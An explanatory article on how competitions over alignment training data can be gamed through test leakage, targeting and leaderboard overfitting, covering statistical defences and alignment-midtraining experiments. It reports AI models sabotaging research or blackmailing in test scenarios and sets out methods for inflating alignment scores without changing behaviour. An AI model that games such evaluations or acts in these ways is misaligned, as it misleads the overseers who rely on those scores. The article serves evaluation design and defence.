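# Gaming and evaluation leakage in competitions over alignment training data

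## How a competition over alignment data works and how it can be gamed

In a competition over alignment training data, entrants submit text. The organiser trains a copy of the same language model on each entry, always in the same way, and ranks the entries by how well the resulting models behave. Alignment here means the match between what an AI system tends to do and what its developers and users want from it, such as telling the truth or letting people switch it off. A model's disposition is how it tends to act across many situations, including ones that no test contains. Organisers want to reward data that improve the disposition, but they can only measure a score, and an entrant can sometimes raise the score without changing the disposition.

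### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large and varied body of text, mostly from the web, to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no consistent way of behaving as an assistant. In post-training, developers give it one by training it to imitate example conversations and then rewarding the answers they prefer.

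Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Its working definition is a phase that uses more specialised data than pretraining, still mixed with general text, and that typically lasts longer than the fine-tuning that follows. In *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe it as the stage when developers introduce better data and teach the model to handle longer texts.

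In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained a fairly small model on 500 billion tokens, midtrained it on 50 billion and fine-tuned it on about 4 billion tokens of conversation. Each run took around 20,000 GPU-hours, too much for any organiser to repeat for every entry. The contest becomes practical if all entries start from the same pretrained base model and differ only in midtraining. Geodesic Research, the group behind the study, has moved away from full pretraining runs, partly because midtraining worked well enough and lets the group work with larger models.

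The relevant kind of training here is alignment midtraining, which *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) defines as training a base model on documents with alignment-relevant content, generally before any assistant training. The documents look like ordinary pretraining text, with no turns between a user and an assistant. Most are synthetic documents, meaning articles, stories and similar texts written by another language model.

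Text about AI can change how a model acts because a base model learns from it how characters described as AI systems usually behave. When developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant, those patterns can influence what it does. Tice and colleagues call them the alignment prior, meaning the distribution of good and bad behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a particular role. Post-training overrides some of these patterns, but demonstrations can't cover every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that a model reverts to the earlier patterns in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Consistent with this, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in one of their fictional scenarios when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models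 given identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

The effect is fragile, however. Baines and colleagues midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. If an organiser post-trains models after training them on the submitted data, this may therefore erase a real difference between entries, but skipping post-training means testing base models that nobody would deploy.

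### The contest, step by step

The organiser first publishes the rules and the fixed recipe, which sets the base model, the training code, the number of tokens an entrant may supply and every other setting. The competition usually also has a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. The benchmark is a public evaluation if entrants can read its items or repeatedly query its scores. A careful organiser adds a held-out evaluation, whose items and scores stay secret until submissions close.

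Entrants then write, select or generate their documents. Anyone with enough computing power can run the recipe themselves, score the result on the public evaluation, discard what fails and try again. The organiser sees only the submission, a large body of text with no record of the drafts or of what the entrant consulted while writing them.

Next, the organiser trains one model on each submission, and the entrant has no control over the training. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) uses this format with AI agents as entrants. The agent submits a dataset, and a script trains the model on it with settings the agent cannot change. For alignment data, the training would probably include a short round of post-training, identical for every model, so that the models can hold a conversation. Since everything except the data is the same, any difference between two models must come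 from the data or from luck. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't reveal whether the data taught the model a disposition or only how to do well on the test.

Finally, the organiser runs the tests and ranks the entries on a leaderboard. The organiser can read every answer the models gave. Entrants see scores, and if the rules let them resubmit, each new score reveals a little about the test, even when its items stay hidden.

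The format comes from capabilities research. *DataComp-LM* (2024) has entrants filter or mix a text corpus, then scores the resulting models on 53 tasks. As of December 2026, no contest using this format for alignment data appears to have published results. The data benchmarks listed in *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) cover work such as filtering, selection and cleaning. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, accepted 16 competitions this year, none with a title that suggests it is about alignment data.

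A writing competition in spring 2026 came fairly close to being a competition over alignment data. Its announcement, *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, offered $5,000 in prizes for essays and stories about AI systems that protect animals and digital minds, with the aim of passing the best ones to AI companies for midtraining. A "compassion probe" scored each entry by measuring how strongly its text activated compassion-related patterns inside a small language model. The announcement doesn't mention training a model on each entry. Contreras Malagón, an independent critic who tried the tool, noted that the entry then in second place was 251 words long and kept repeating words such as "compassion" and "suffering". Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures' *Selected Stories* contains the six winners but no results from any model trained on them.

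Two other projects share part of the format. In *Adversarial Arena*, ten university teams competed to produce safety conversations about cybersecurity, but the 19,683 conversations went into one common dataset. The closest project is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents with equal computing budgets compete on a leaderboard to repair alignment failures in small models. However, those agents worked in post-training and mostly chose the training method as well as the data. The evidence about gaming therefore has to come from related settings, and how much of it carries over varies by case.

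### Three routes to an unearned score

The most direct way to game the competition is to submit text that resembles the test items. Suppose a public item reads: "A technician has scheduled a script that will shut you down at midnight. You are able to delete it. Do you (A) leave it alone or (B) delete it?" An entrant submits 5,000 stories in which an AI finds a shutdown script late in the evening, thinks it over and leaves it alone. A model trained on these stories picks (A), but it may have learned very little beyond how to respond to this scenario.

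Another way to game the competition is to teach surface refusals, in which a model declines a request because of its phrasing or format rather than because it is harmful. For example, a safety test might consist of harmful requests, many of which begin with "Hypothetically, how would someone", and score a model by counting its refusals. An entrant could raise the score by submitting documents in which assistants refuse any request that begins with that phrase. The trained model would then refuse to tell a student how, hypothetically, someone would take elephants across the Alps, but would still explain how to forge a prescription to anyone who asked directly.

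An entrant can also tune its data to known behavioural probes, which are fixed questions or scenarios from which researchers infer a disposition. If everyone knows that the organiser asks each model "Would you try to stop your developers from retraining you?", an entrant can submit thousands of invented interviews in which AI systems reply that they would welcome the correction. A model trained on them will then reply in the same way. That reply doesn't establish whether the model would leave the training files alone if it had access to them, and Baines and colleagues give some reason to worry. Their charter-following model and the version that 164 examples had turned towards profit looked much the same in conversation, as both knew the charter's clauses and claimed at similar rates to prefer rules over profit.

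### Leakage, targeting and the shutdown story

Leakage means that test items, or rewordings of them, enter the training data. Targeting means choosing or writing data to match a test's topics, format or scoring without using its items. The midnight stories could result from either and read almost the same. They are leakage if the entrant asked a language model for 5,000 variations on the public item, and targeting if the entrant knew only that the test had a section on shutdown.

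Real training sets can come close to leakage. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) starts from roughly 185,000 prompts, some of them from public safety benchmarks, and excludes the evaluation examples. This is not leakage by the definitions above, but a test from the same family of benchmarks would probably overstate the model's performance more than a test from another source. Chen and colleagues had stricter rules that barred benchmark data in any form, and they enforced them by having a monitoring model read each agent's code.

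Kutasov and colleagues think targeted training is sensible when the problem is narrow, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training). They object to it when the test scenario represents a much broader failure, because the training may fix the model's behavior in that scenario without fixing the broader failure.

Legitimate training data are harder to tell apart from leaked test items in an alignment competition than in a mathematics competition, because the right answers to alignment tests are rarely secret. A worked solution to a mathematics test question should not appear in a submission, since the entrant could have taught the same algebra with other numbers. But everybody knows that a model should leave a shutdown script alone, and an honest entrant who wants to teach this will write about AI systems that face shutdown and accept it.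 The competition exists to find such documents, yet they are also the ones that a search for near-copies of test items is most likely to flag.

The same ambiguity has come up in research where nobody was competing. Tice and colleagues openly generated their documents from test questions, by design, and held back a second set of questions for comparison. In a comment on the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining*, Fabien still guessed that much of the effect might come from how closely the documents resembled the questions, which could be true without anyone cheating. Resemblance between a submission and a test is weak evidence about the entrant's intentions, and deleting everything that resembles the test may also delete the material that teaches the intended behavior.

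### Taking a score gain apart

A higher score may reflect several changes in the model. Its disposition may have changed, which is what the organiser wants. It may also have become more familiar with the format, either by getting better at two-option questions or by learning that the cautious-sounding option tends to be scored as correct. Tice and colleagues gave all their models about a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice so that each would be familiar with the format, and a fixed training recipe could do the same. Finally, the model may recall particular test items.

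The rest is chance. On a test of 200 items, a model that would choose well 75% of the time in the long run will typically score about 3 points above or below that, and the random order of the training data adds more variation. Entrants can exploit this by running the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, which made up most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught.

Near and far evaluations help separate these parts. A near evaluation closely resembles the submitted data, while a far evaluation measures the same disposition in a different format or setting. In an invented contest about accepting shutdown, a comparison model trained by the same recipe on unrelated text behaves well in 50% of cases on every test. Entry A leads on the public two-option questions with 80%, against 74% for Entry B. The organiser then retrains a model on each entry several times and averages the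 scores, writes new questions on the same topic in the same format, and finally runs the models as agents on a computer, where a shutdown notice appears among the files and there are no options to choose from.

| Percentage of cases in which the model behaves well | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions, leaderboard run | 80 | 74 |
| Public questions, average of repeated runs | 77 | 73 |
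| Fresh questions, same format (near) | 65 | 72 |
| Work as an agent (far) | 53 | 68 |

The leaderboard wrongly ranked Entry A above Entry B, even though B produced a larger change in disposition. Each step down the table removes one part of the gain. Entry A gained 30 points over the comparison model, of which 3 came from chance, 12 from recall of the public items, 12 from familiarity with the format and 3 from a changed disposition. Entry B gained 24 points, with 1 from chance, 1 from recall, 4 from format and 18 from disposition.

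Something similar happened at Anthropic, with chat and agent transcripts in place of documents. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios built like their own test, in which an AI has a chance to sabotage or blackmail someone to further its goal, and fine-tuned a model on good responses to them. The best version cut the measured rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data. But this training did not improve results on held-out automated audits. They also trained a model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, which look much less like the test. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model matched the best results on the test and also did better on an older version of the audit.

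The subtraction in the table is simpler than any real case would be, because it assumes that the parts add up and that a given change in disposition affects every test score equally. A small model may fail the agent task because it cannot handle the files, and so look as if its disposition never changed. A real change in disposition that appears only in conversation would be counted as familiarity with the format.

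A far score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with what the documents recommend. In the experiments for OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, one model trained on stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems and another on stories and articles about badly behaved ones. On most of the chat tests the two scored about the same, and neither scored below a model that had trained on no such documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the topic of alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaved. An organiser could check for this by training one more model on a reversed copy of a winning submission, in which the AI makes the opposite choices in the same scenarios.

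## What theory says about ranking entrants by a measured score

A test score that tracks good behaviour before a contest may stop tracking it once the highest score wins a prize. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control.

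### Four ways for a score to go wrong

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, and each can occur in a contest over alignment data.

In the regressional variant, the score equals the goal plus random noise, so an organiser who picks the highest score tends to favour entries with lucky noise. Suppose the true pass rates of the entries have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise has one of 3.5 points. An entry that scores 12 points above the mean is then, on average, only about 8 points better than the mean. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, suggests that this variant is the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct for the noise. But the correction shrinks every entry's distance from the mean by the same third, so it doesn't change the ranking, and an entry can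 still win through luck.

The extremal variant arises when the score and the goal are correlated in the ordinary range but not outside it. Among ordinary collections of text, those with more stories about AI systems accepting shutdown may well produce better-behaved models. An entry made up entirely of such stories is far outside that range. Its model might pass every shutdown question but also abandon its work whenever a file contains the word "shutdown".

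In the causal variant, the organiser's intervention breaks the link between score and behaviour. Suppose that in trial runs, the models that did well on a shutdown quiz also behaved well as agents, because training on documents that explain why human oversight matters improved both. Hoping for better agents, the organiser adds quiz practice to the fixed recipe. Every entry's quiz score goes up, but the agents behave as before, so quiz scores now predict their behaviour less well.

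The adversarial variant involves other people with their own aims. Some exploit a choice they know the organiser will make. For example, a software company could fill a high-scoring submission with praise for its products, so that the organiser selects the praise along with the good behaviour. In other cases the reward itself creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. The 5,000 midnight shutdown stories described earlier would be an example, as nobody would write them without a prize.

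The harm from selection depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, a goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is weak. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the entries with the highest scores are worse than those just below them. Errors from luck on a test are close to normally distributed, but gains from gaming probably aren't, because most entrants may gain nothing while a few gain 20 or 30 points. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but those few entrants could still fill the top of the leaderboard.

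### How lucky the best entry is

Suppose nobody games the contest, and 150 entrants submit data of equal quality. Every trained model has a true pass rate of 50%, and the test has 200 items. The standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. The winner should therefore score about 59%, 9 points above its true rate.

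Halving this inflation, known as the winner's curse, takes four times as many items. Cutting the field from 150 entries to 15 reduces it only from about 9 points to 6, and increasing the field to 15,000 would raise it to about 14.

Training also adds noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports repeated training runs on the same data that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the examples. The resulting variance in scores was roughly twice the variance from sampling test items. If a data contest had the same ratio, training noise would have a standard deviation of 5 points. Adding test items does little to reduce training noise, but the organiser can train several models on each submission and average their scores. Even a single trained model can score differently when someone reruns the test, and *A Sober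 Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points from this source on small mathematics tests.

The table gives the winner's expected inflation, in points, when all entries are equally good and their errors are independent.

| Contest | No training noise | Training noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 150 entries, 200 items, 1 run each | 9 | 16 |
| 150 entries, 800 items, 1 run each | 5 | 14 |
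| 15 entries, 200 items, 1 run each | 6 | 11 |
| 150 entries, 200 items, 5 runs each | 9 | 11 |
| 15 entries, 800 items, 5 runs each | 3 | 5 |

Training five models on each of 150 entries takes 750 runs. Training one model on each entry, then five new models on each of the 15 that score highest, takes only 225. The second round needs new test items, because the finalists got there partly through luck on the old ones.

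Real inflation is usually smaller than these figures. Entries differ in quality, and models that share a base model tend to pass and fail the same items, so their scores rise and fall together. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both when estimating inflation. It ranks the models again on smaller random samples of a benchmark's tasks, measures how far each winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks, and scales the result to the benchmark's full size. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks and 173 models, the simple calculation would give about 5 points of inflation for the leaders, while the paper estimates 0.9.

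Across 14 benchmarks, their corrections for first place range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks. As a check, they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. Even an inflation of 0.9 points matters when the leaders are close. During 2025, 7 of the 13 increases in the top score on SWE-bench Verified were smaller than that. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't remove the inflation, because it comes from which tasks happen to be on the test.

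A contest that trains a model on every entry will probably use small models, and these often score close to chance. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters during their first 200 billion tokens of training. Scores on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, stayed not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and for most of that period they didn't consistently separate the larger models from the smaller ones. The differences became much clearer when the researchers presented the questions as text to complete, without a list of options.

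Guessing also hides differences in disposition. Suppose a small model understands only a fifth of the two-option questions on an alignment test and guesses at the rest. If better data raise its rate of good choices from 70% to 80% on the questions it understands, its total score rises only from 54% to 56%. The organiser would need about 5,000 questions for a two-point gap to reach two standard errors.

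An organiser can look for such problems before the contest opens. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared small models with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same 25 text collections. For each benchmark, it divided the spread of scores between models by the fluctuation of a model's score over the last few saved versions from its training run. This ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often the small models' ranking held for the larger ones, but neither the spread nor the fluctuation was informative alone. The fluctuation also tracked the noise from changing the seed or the data order, so a single run gives a rough estimate of that noise. Averaging the scores of the last few saved versions reduces the noise without extra training. These were all capability benchmarks, and it is unclear whether alignment tests would have similar ratios.

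### Why repeated scoring does more harm than one final test

The calculations so far assume that entrants finish their submissions before seeing any scores. On an open leaderboard, they can use each score to design the next submission, and the usual error estimates then fail.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a test with hidden yes-or-no answers. On a 200-item test, an attacker could submit 150 random answer sheets, keep those that got at least half the items right, and answer each item with the majority answer among them. The kept sheets are, on average, slightly more accurate than chance, and the majority vote combines their advantages. The combined sheet would score about 68% on the test, compared with 59% for the best single sheet, but only 50% on new items. The largest gap between a sheet's test score and its accuracy on new items grows with the square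 root of the number of sheets under this attack, but only with the square root of the logarithm of that number when the sheets are chosen in advance.

In a data contest, the trained model produces the answers, so an entrant can't submit answer sheets. The entrant could instead submit different mixtures of document batches and then combine the batches from the mixtures that scored well. This gives less control over individual answers, and each score requires a training run, so the attack would be slower. But the organiser can't limit the number of tries on a public evaluation.

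Careful researchers can make the same mistake by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of another 10,000, kept aside for checking. Each example had 10,000 random variables and a random label. The analyst picked 500 variables that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

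The reusable holdout, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, limits what entrants learn about the hidden data. In a contest, the organiser would compare an entrant's public score with their score on the hidden items. If the two are close, the entrant learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, the entrant receives the hidden score with random noise added, which uses up one of a fixed number of such answers. The organiser also adds noise to the threshold. This use of noise comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single item can affect what the entrant sees. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as the number of disagreements stays below roughly the square of the number of items.

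However, the proof requires more than a million hidden examples to answer 150 queries to within 10 points with a 5% risk of failure. In the simulation, the method prevented overfitting with only 10,000 hidden examples, using weaker settings than the proof requires.

Blum and Hardt's own solution, the Ladder, is designed for leaderboards. It works as follows:

1. The organiser scores a new submission on the hidden items.
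2. The organiser compares the result with the entrant's best published score so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best score again.

With a margin of 3 points and a best score of 60, a submission that scores 62 leaves the entrant at 60, while one that scores 64 moves the entrant to 63. The entrant therefore learns almost nothing from small changes in the hidden score.

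The proof relies on the published score changing rarely. With a margin of 3 points, it can rise only about 33 times between 0 and 100, however many submissions the entrant makes. This limits the number of possible histories of published scores, and Blum and Hardt apply the ordinary bound for submissions chosen in advance across all these histories at once. For k submissions and n hidden items, the published best score is, with high probability, within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times (log(k)/n)^(1/2).

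These guarantees are weak for a small test. If the constant is 1, 150 submissions and 200 items give a possible error of 37 points, and 20,000 items still give 9. The Ladder did better when Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard based on 4,000 hidden labels. They used a version that sets the margin by how consistently a new submission beats the old one across items. The attack badly inflated scores on an ordinary leaderboard, but the Ladder's error stayed about as small as the amount luck added to the best random submission's score.

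*Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to game a competition leaderboard when the sample is small. The simulated dataset had 120 cases, about 40 of them hidden and used to compute the leaderboard score, and 1,000 variables with no real connection to the outcome. The attacker submits a model for each variable in turn and notes which one caused the last improvement in the published score. That variable happens to fit the hidden cases, so the attacker keeps it and repeats the process to find another to add. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, while the true error was about 1, no better than always guessing the average.

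The attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, far more than an organiser who trains a model each time would accept. Chaibub Neto and colleagues reduced the leak by publishing an average over a few random resamples of the hidden cases. Ten resamples left enough noise to hide the jumps, but 100 did not. An attacker can still submit the same entry many times and average out the noise, so the researchers recommend limiting submissions or rejecting duplicates. The limit also has to apply to people rather than accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

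If the organiser publishes no scores from the hidden test until the deadline, entrants can't adapt to it. The organiser then only has to correct for luck in the best entry's score, but honest entrants lose feedback that could have helped them improve their data.

### Entrants who respond to the rules

These methods do little against targeting, which needs no knowledge of the items. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models targeting as a game between an evaluator and a developer, here the organiser and an entrant. The organiser wants good performance on every task that matters, weighted by the task's importance to society. The entrant wants the highest published score. Neither knows every task, and the entrant may know of some that the organiser has never considered. The organiser announces how it will choose tasks and calculate scores, the entrant picks a model, and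 the organiser then runs the test.

If the organiser publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves some out, the entrant has no reason to prepare for the omitted ones, and society may get a worse model than it could have had. Truong and colleagues show that the organiser can do better by drawing one task at random from a private list. The entrant's best response is to prepare for every task that might be drawn, in proportion to how likely it seems. The loss to society is at most 4 × B × D, where B is the largest possible difference in performance between two models on any task. D measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the entrant's beliefs about the test differ from the true importance of the tasks. The loss is zero if the beliefs match perfectly, but even a D of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 0.4 × B.

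The result depends on the entrant overestimating how broadly the organiser tests. Suppose the organiser has only chat questions about shutdown, but the entrant suspects that it also tests models as agents. The entrant will then write data for both. If the entrant learns that there are only chat questions, it no longer has an incentive to cover agents.

Repeated contests make this more likely, because each round reveals some of the tasks. In the model, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to r/(r + F), where r is the number of tasks drawn so far and F is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and 20 drawn in each round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. The organiser can also keep adding tasks in areas the test covers poorly. In a simulation with 400 tasks, where the evaluator at first overlooked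 four of eight skills, the loss grew steadily without such additions but rose and then fell with them.

The theoretical model has a single entrant who maximises the expected score, but a prize for first place can favour an entry with a lower expected score. For example, an organiser might test 150 entries on one topic drawn at random from ten. Of these, 149 produce models that behave well in 70% of cases on every topic, and the last produces a model that does so in 90% of cases on one topic and 50% on the others. This specialist averages only 54%, but it wins one contest in ten, while each of the others wins less than one in 150. Averaging the score over several topics removes most of this advantage, though it also reveals more of the test.

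Prizes for first place also reward submitting multiple entries. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models producers who value having the top-ranked model and choose which models to enter, including clones. In a data contest, an entrant could submit ten lightly reworded copies of one set of documents. With training noise of 5 points, the best-scoring copy would on average score almost 8 points above the true rate that all ten share.

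*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the datasets in a multi-dataset benchmark as voters in an election and studies how many of them a developer must train on to put a chosen model in first place. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm finds the smallest sufficient set of datasets, but this wouldn't protect a contest with a dozen sub-tests, since a computer can check all 4,096 combinations. An organiser could run the same check in advance to see how many sub-tests an entrant would have to target.

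Competition may also make entries more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers as dividing their investment between capabilities to maximise their win rate. Developers with similar methods can end up with similar models, while differences in what each does well can keep them specialised. Entrants who generate documents with the same language model and check them against the same public test may therefore submit much the same data.

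### A valid test of the wrong thing

The guarantees for the reusable holdout and the Ladder concern overfitting to a fixed sample of items. They limit the gap between a score on, say, 200 hidden questions and the pass rate on an endless supply of similar questions, but they don't cover how well such questions measure the disposition the organiser cares about.

In the invented contest in the previous section, a hidden test with few published scores would have limited Entry A's drop between the public questions and fresh ones. But even a million hidden two-option questions would not have revealed its further drop when the model worked as an agent. Truong and colleagues address tasks missing from the test, but their solution works only if entrants expect those tasks to come up.

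The designers of a 2018 competition on detecting radioactive material in cities nearly set a test of this kind. Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *How to Host a Data Competition*, report that the first simulated data all came from one stretch of a single street. Entrants would have learned to find a source on that street, but the aim was to find one on any American street. Secret test data from the same simulation would have come from the same street, and so would have confirmed that the winning method worked. The designers noticed how similar the simulated drives were and had the simulation rebuilt before the competition opened. The problem would have been harder to fix later, since hosts set the scoring rule in advance and can't revise it after seeing the entries.

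## Experiments with documents written from the test questions

Tice and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles what an entrant with access to the test questions could do. They generated training documents from one set of test questions and held back another set for comparison. This was a disclosed research design, not gaming, and was meant to make the effect as strong as possible. The experiment shows how much such documents can change a score, and later studies examined whether behaviour in other settings also changes.

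### From test question to training document

The test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation in which an AI could gain something by misbehaving, and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it faithful to the current AI's goals. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote all the questions from texts about AI safety. The 2,671 "Article" questions came from blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and a long scenario about AI development. The 1,503 "Textbook" questions came from ten chapters of an introductory textbook.

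For each Article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses the aligned action, and about as many in which it chooses the misaligned one. The writing model received the question, both answers, and instructions to explain why the AI acted as it did and rejected the alternative, without repeating the wording of either option. The documents look like research papers, news articles, textbook chapters or film summaries. In a contest, they would count as leakage even if no sentence matched, because each one reworks a particular test question.

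The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most mentions of AI removed. The others were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents. For some of these models, the documents made up about 1% of the text throughout pretraining and midtraining. For others, the documents appeared only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens after it. Because of the multiple-choice practice mentioned earlier, the documents didn't have to teach the multiple-choice format.

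The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. For the post-trained models, the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Article, base model | Textbook, base model | Article, post-trained | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
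| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Aligned documents at the end only | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Misaligned documents at the end only | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |

Including aligned documents throughout training cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the Article questions and from 40% to 6% on the Textbook questions. Including misaligned documents throughout raised the Article rate to 51% and left the Textbook rate at 40%, so the rate rose only on the questions the documents were written from. But when misaligned documents appeared only late in training, both rates rose by 20 points or more.

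The late-training results are the most relevant to a data contest, where submissions enter at midtraining. When aligned documents made up 500 million of the final billion training tokens, the base model made the misaligned choice only about 1% of the time. Tice and colleagues paid roughly $500 to generate a billion tokens, so an entrant who had the questions could generate 500 million for about $250. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by only 2 to 4 points.

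Every model had the same post-training: 2.15 million example conversations, then about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Post-training narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them. The model trained on aligned documents throughout pretraining made the misaligned choice on 9% of Article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the rate for the model trained on aligned documents only at the end of pretraining rose from about 1% to 9%, or to 15% without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues attribute this rise to a mismatch between their documents, which are about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and the safety examples in post-training, which are mostly about users who make harmful requests.

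Post-training also changed the ranking. Before it, using aligned documents only in midtraining worked slightly better than using them throughout, but afterwards it worked less well. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout was worse than the ordinary model before post-training and clearly better after it. One possible reason, from earlier work by other researchers, is that a model with more exposure to bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. Because the ranking changed, an organiser could pick a different winner depending on whether it tests before or after post-training. The smaller differences may also be due to chance, since pretraining was too expensive to repeat.

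A post-trained score of 9% is not exceptional either. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size that the Allen Institute for AI released before these documents existed, scored 8% on the Article questions and 4% on the Textbook questions with the same instruction.

### How independent the Textbook questions are

The aligned documents improved the Textbook score by 34 points and the Article score by 36. If the models had mostly recalled particular questions, the Textbook gain would have been much smaller, so recall probably explains little of the result.

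Familiarity with this kind of question could explain much more. The two sets have the same writer and two-option format, and their topics overlap, including deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight. They also share habits of wording. In the examples Tice and colleagues print from both sets, about half of the misaligned options contain an excuse beginning with "since", such as "since the delay costs are significant", while almost none of the aligned options do. Many aligned options admit a drawback with "even though". The documents don't quote the options, so models wouldn't learn this pattern directly from them, and nobody has checked whether the models used it. But an entrant who noticed the pattern could write documents from which models would learn it, and would gain on both sets.

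The researchers checked their answer key with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the answer key is clear. It also shows that a capable model can easily identify the answer the test-writer expects, even if it isn't disposed to act that way.

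Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Both worked much less well than the documents written from the test questions. They acknowledge that the main reason may be those documents' similarity to the test, although the stories also spend many of their words on plot and scenery. Training on the aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality questionnaire but hardly changed its broader traits. Post-training removed most of the differences.

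The researchers also fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and the aligned documents did not consistently prevent this. The models were too weak for tests with tools and long tasks, so it is unknown how they would have acted as agents.

If an organiser generated one pool of questions, published half and hid the other half, the hidden half would resemble the Textbook set. An entrant who wrote documents from the public half could then expect almost the full gain on the hidden half.

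### The same documents in a reasoning model

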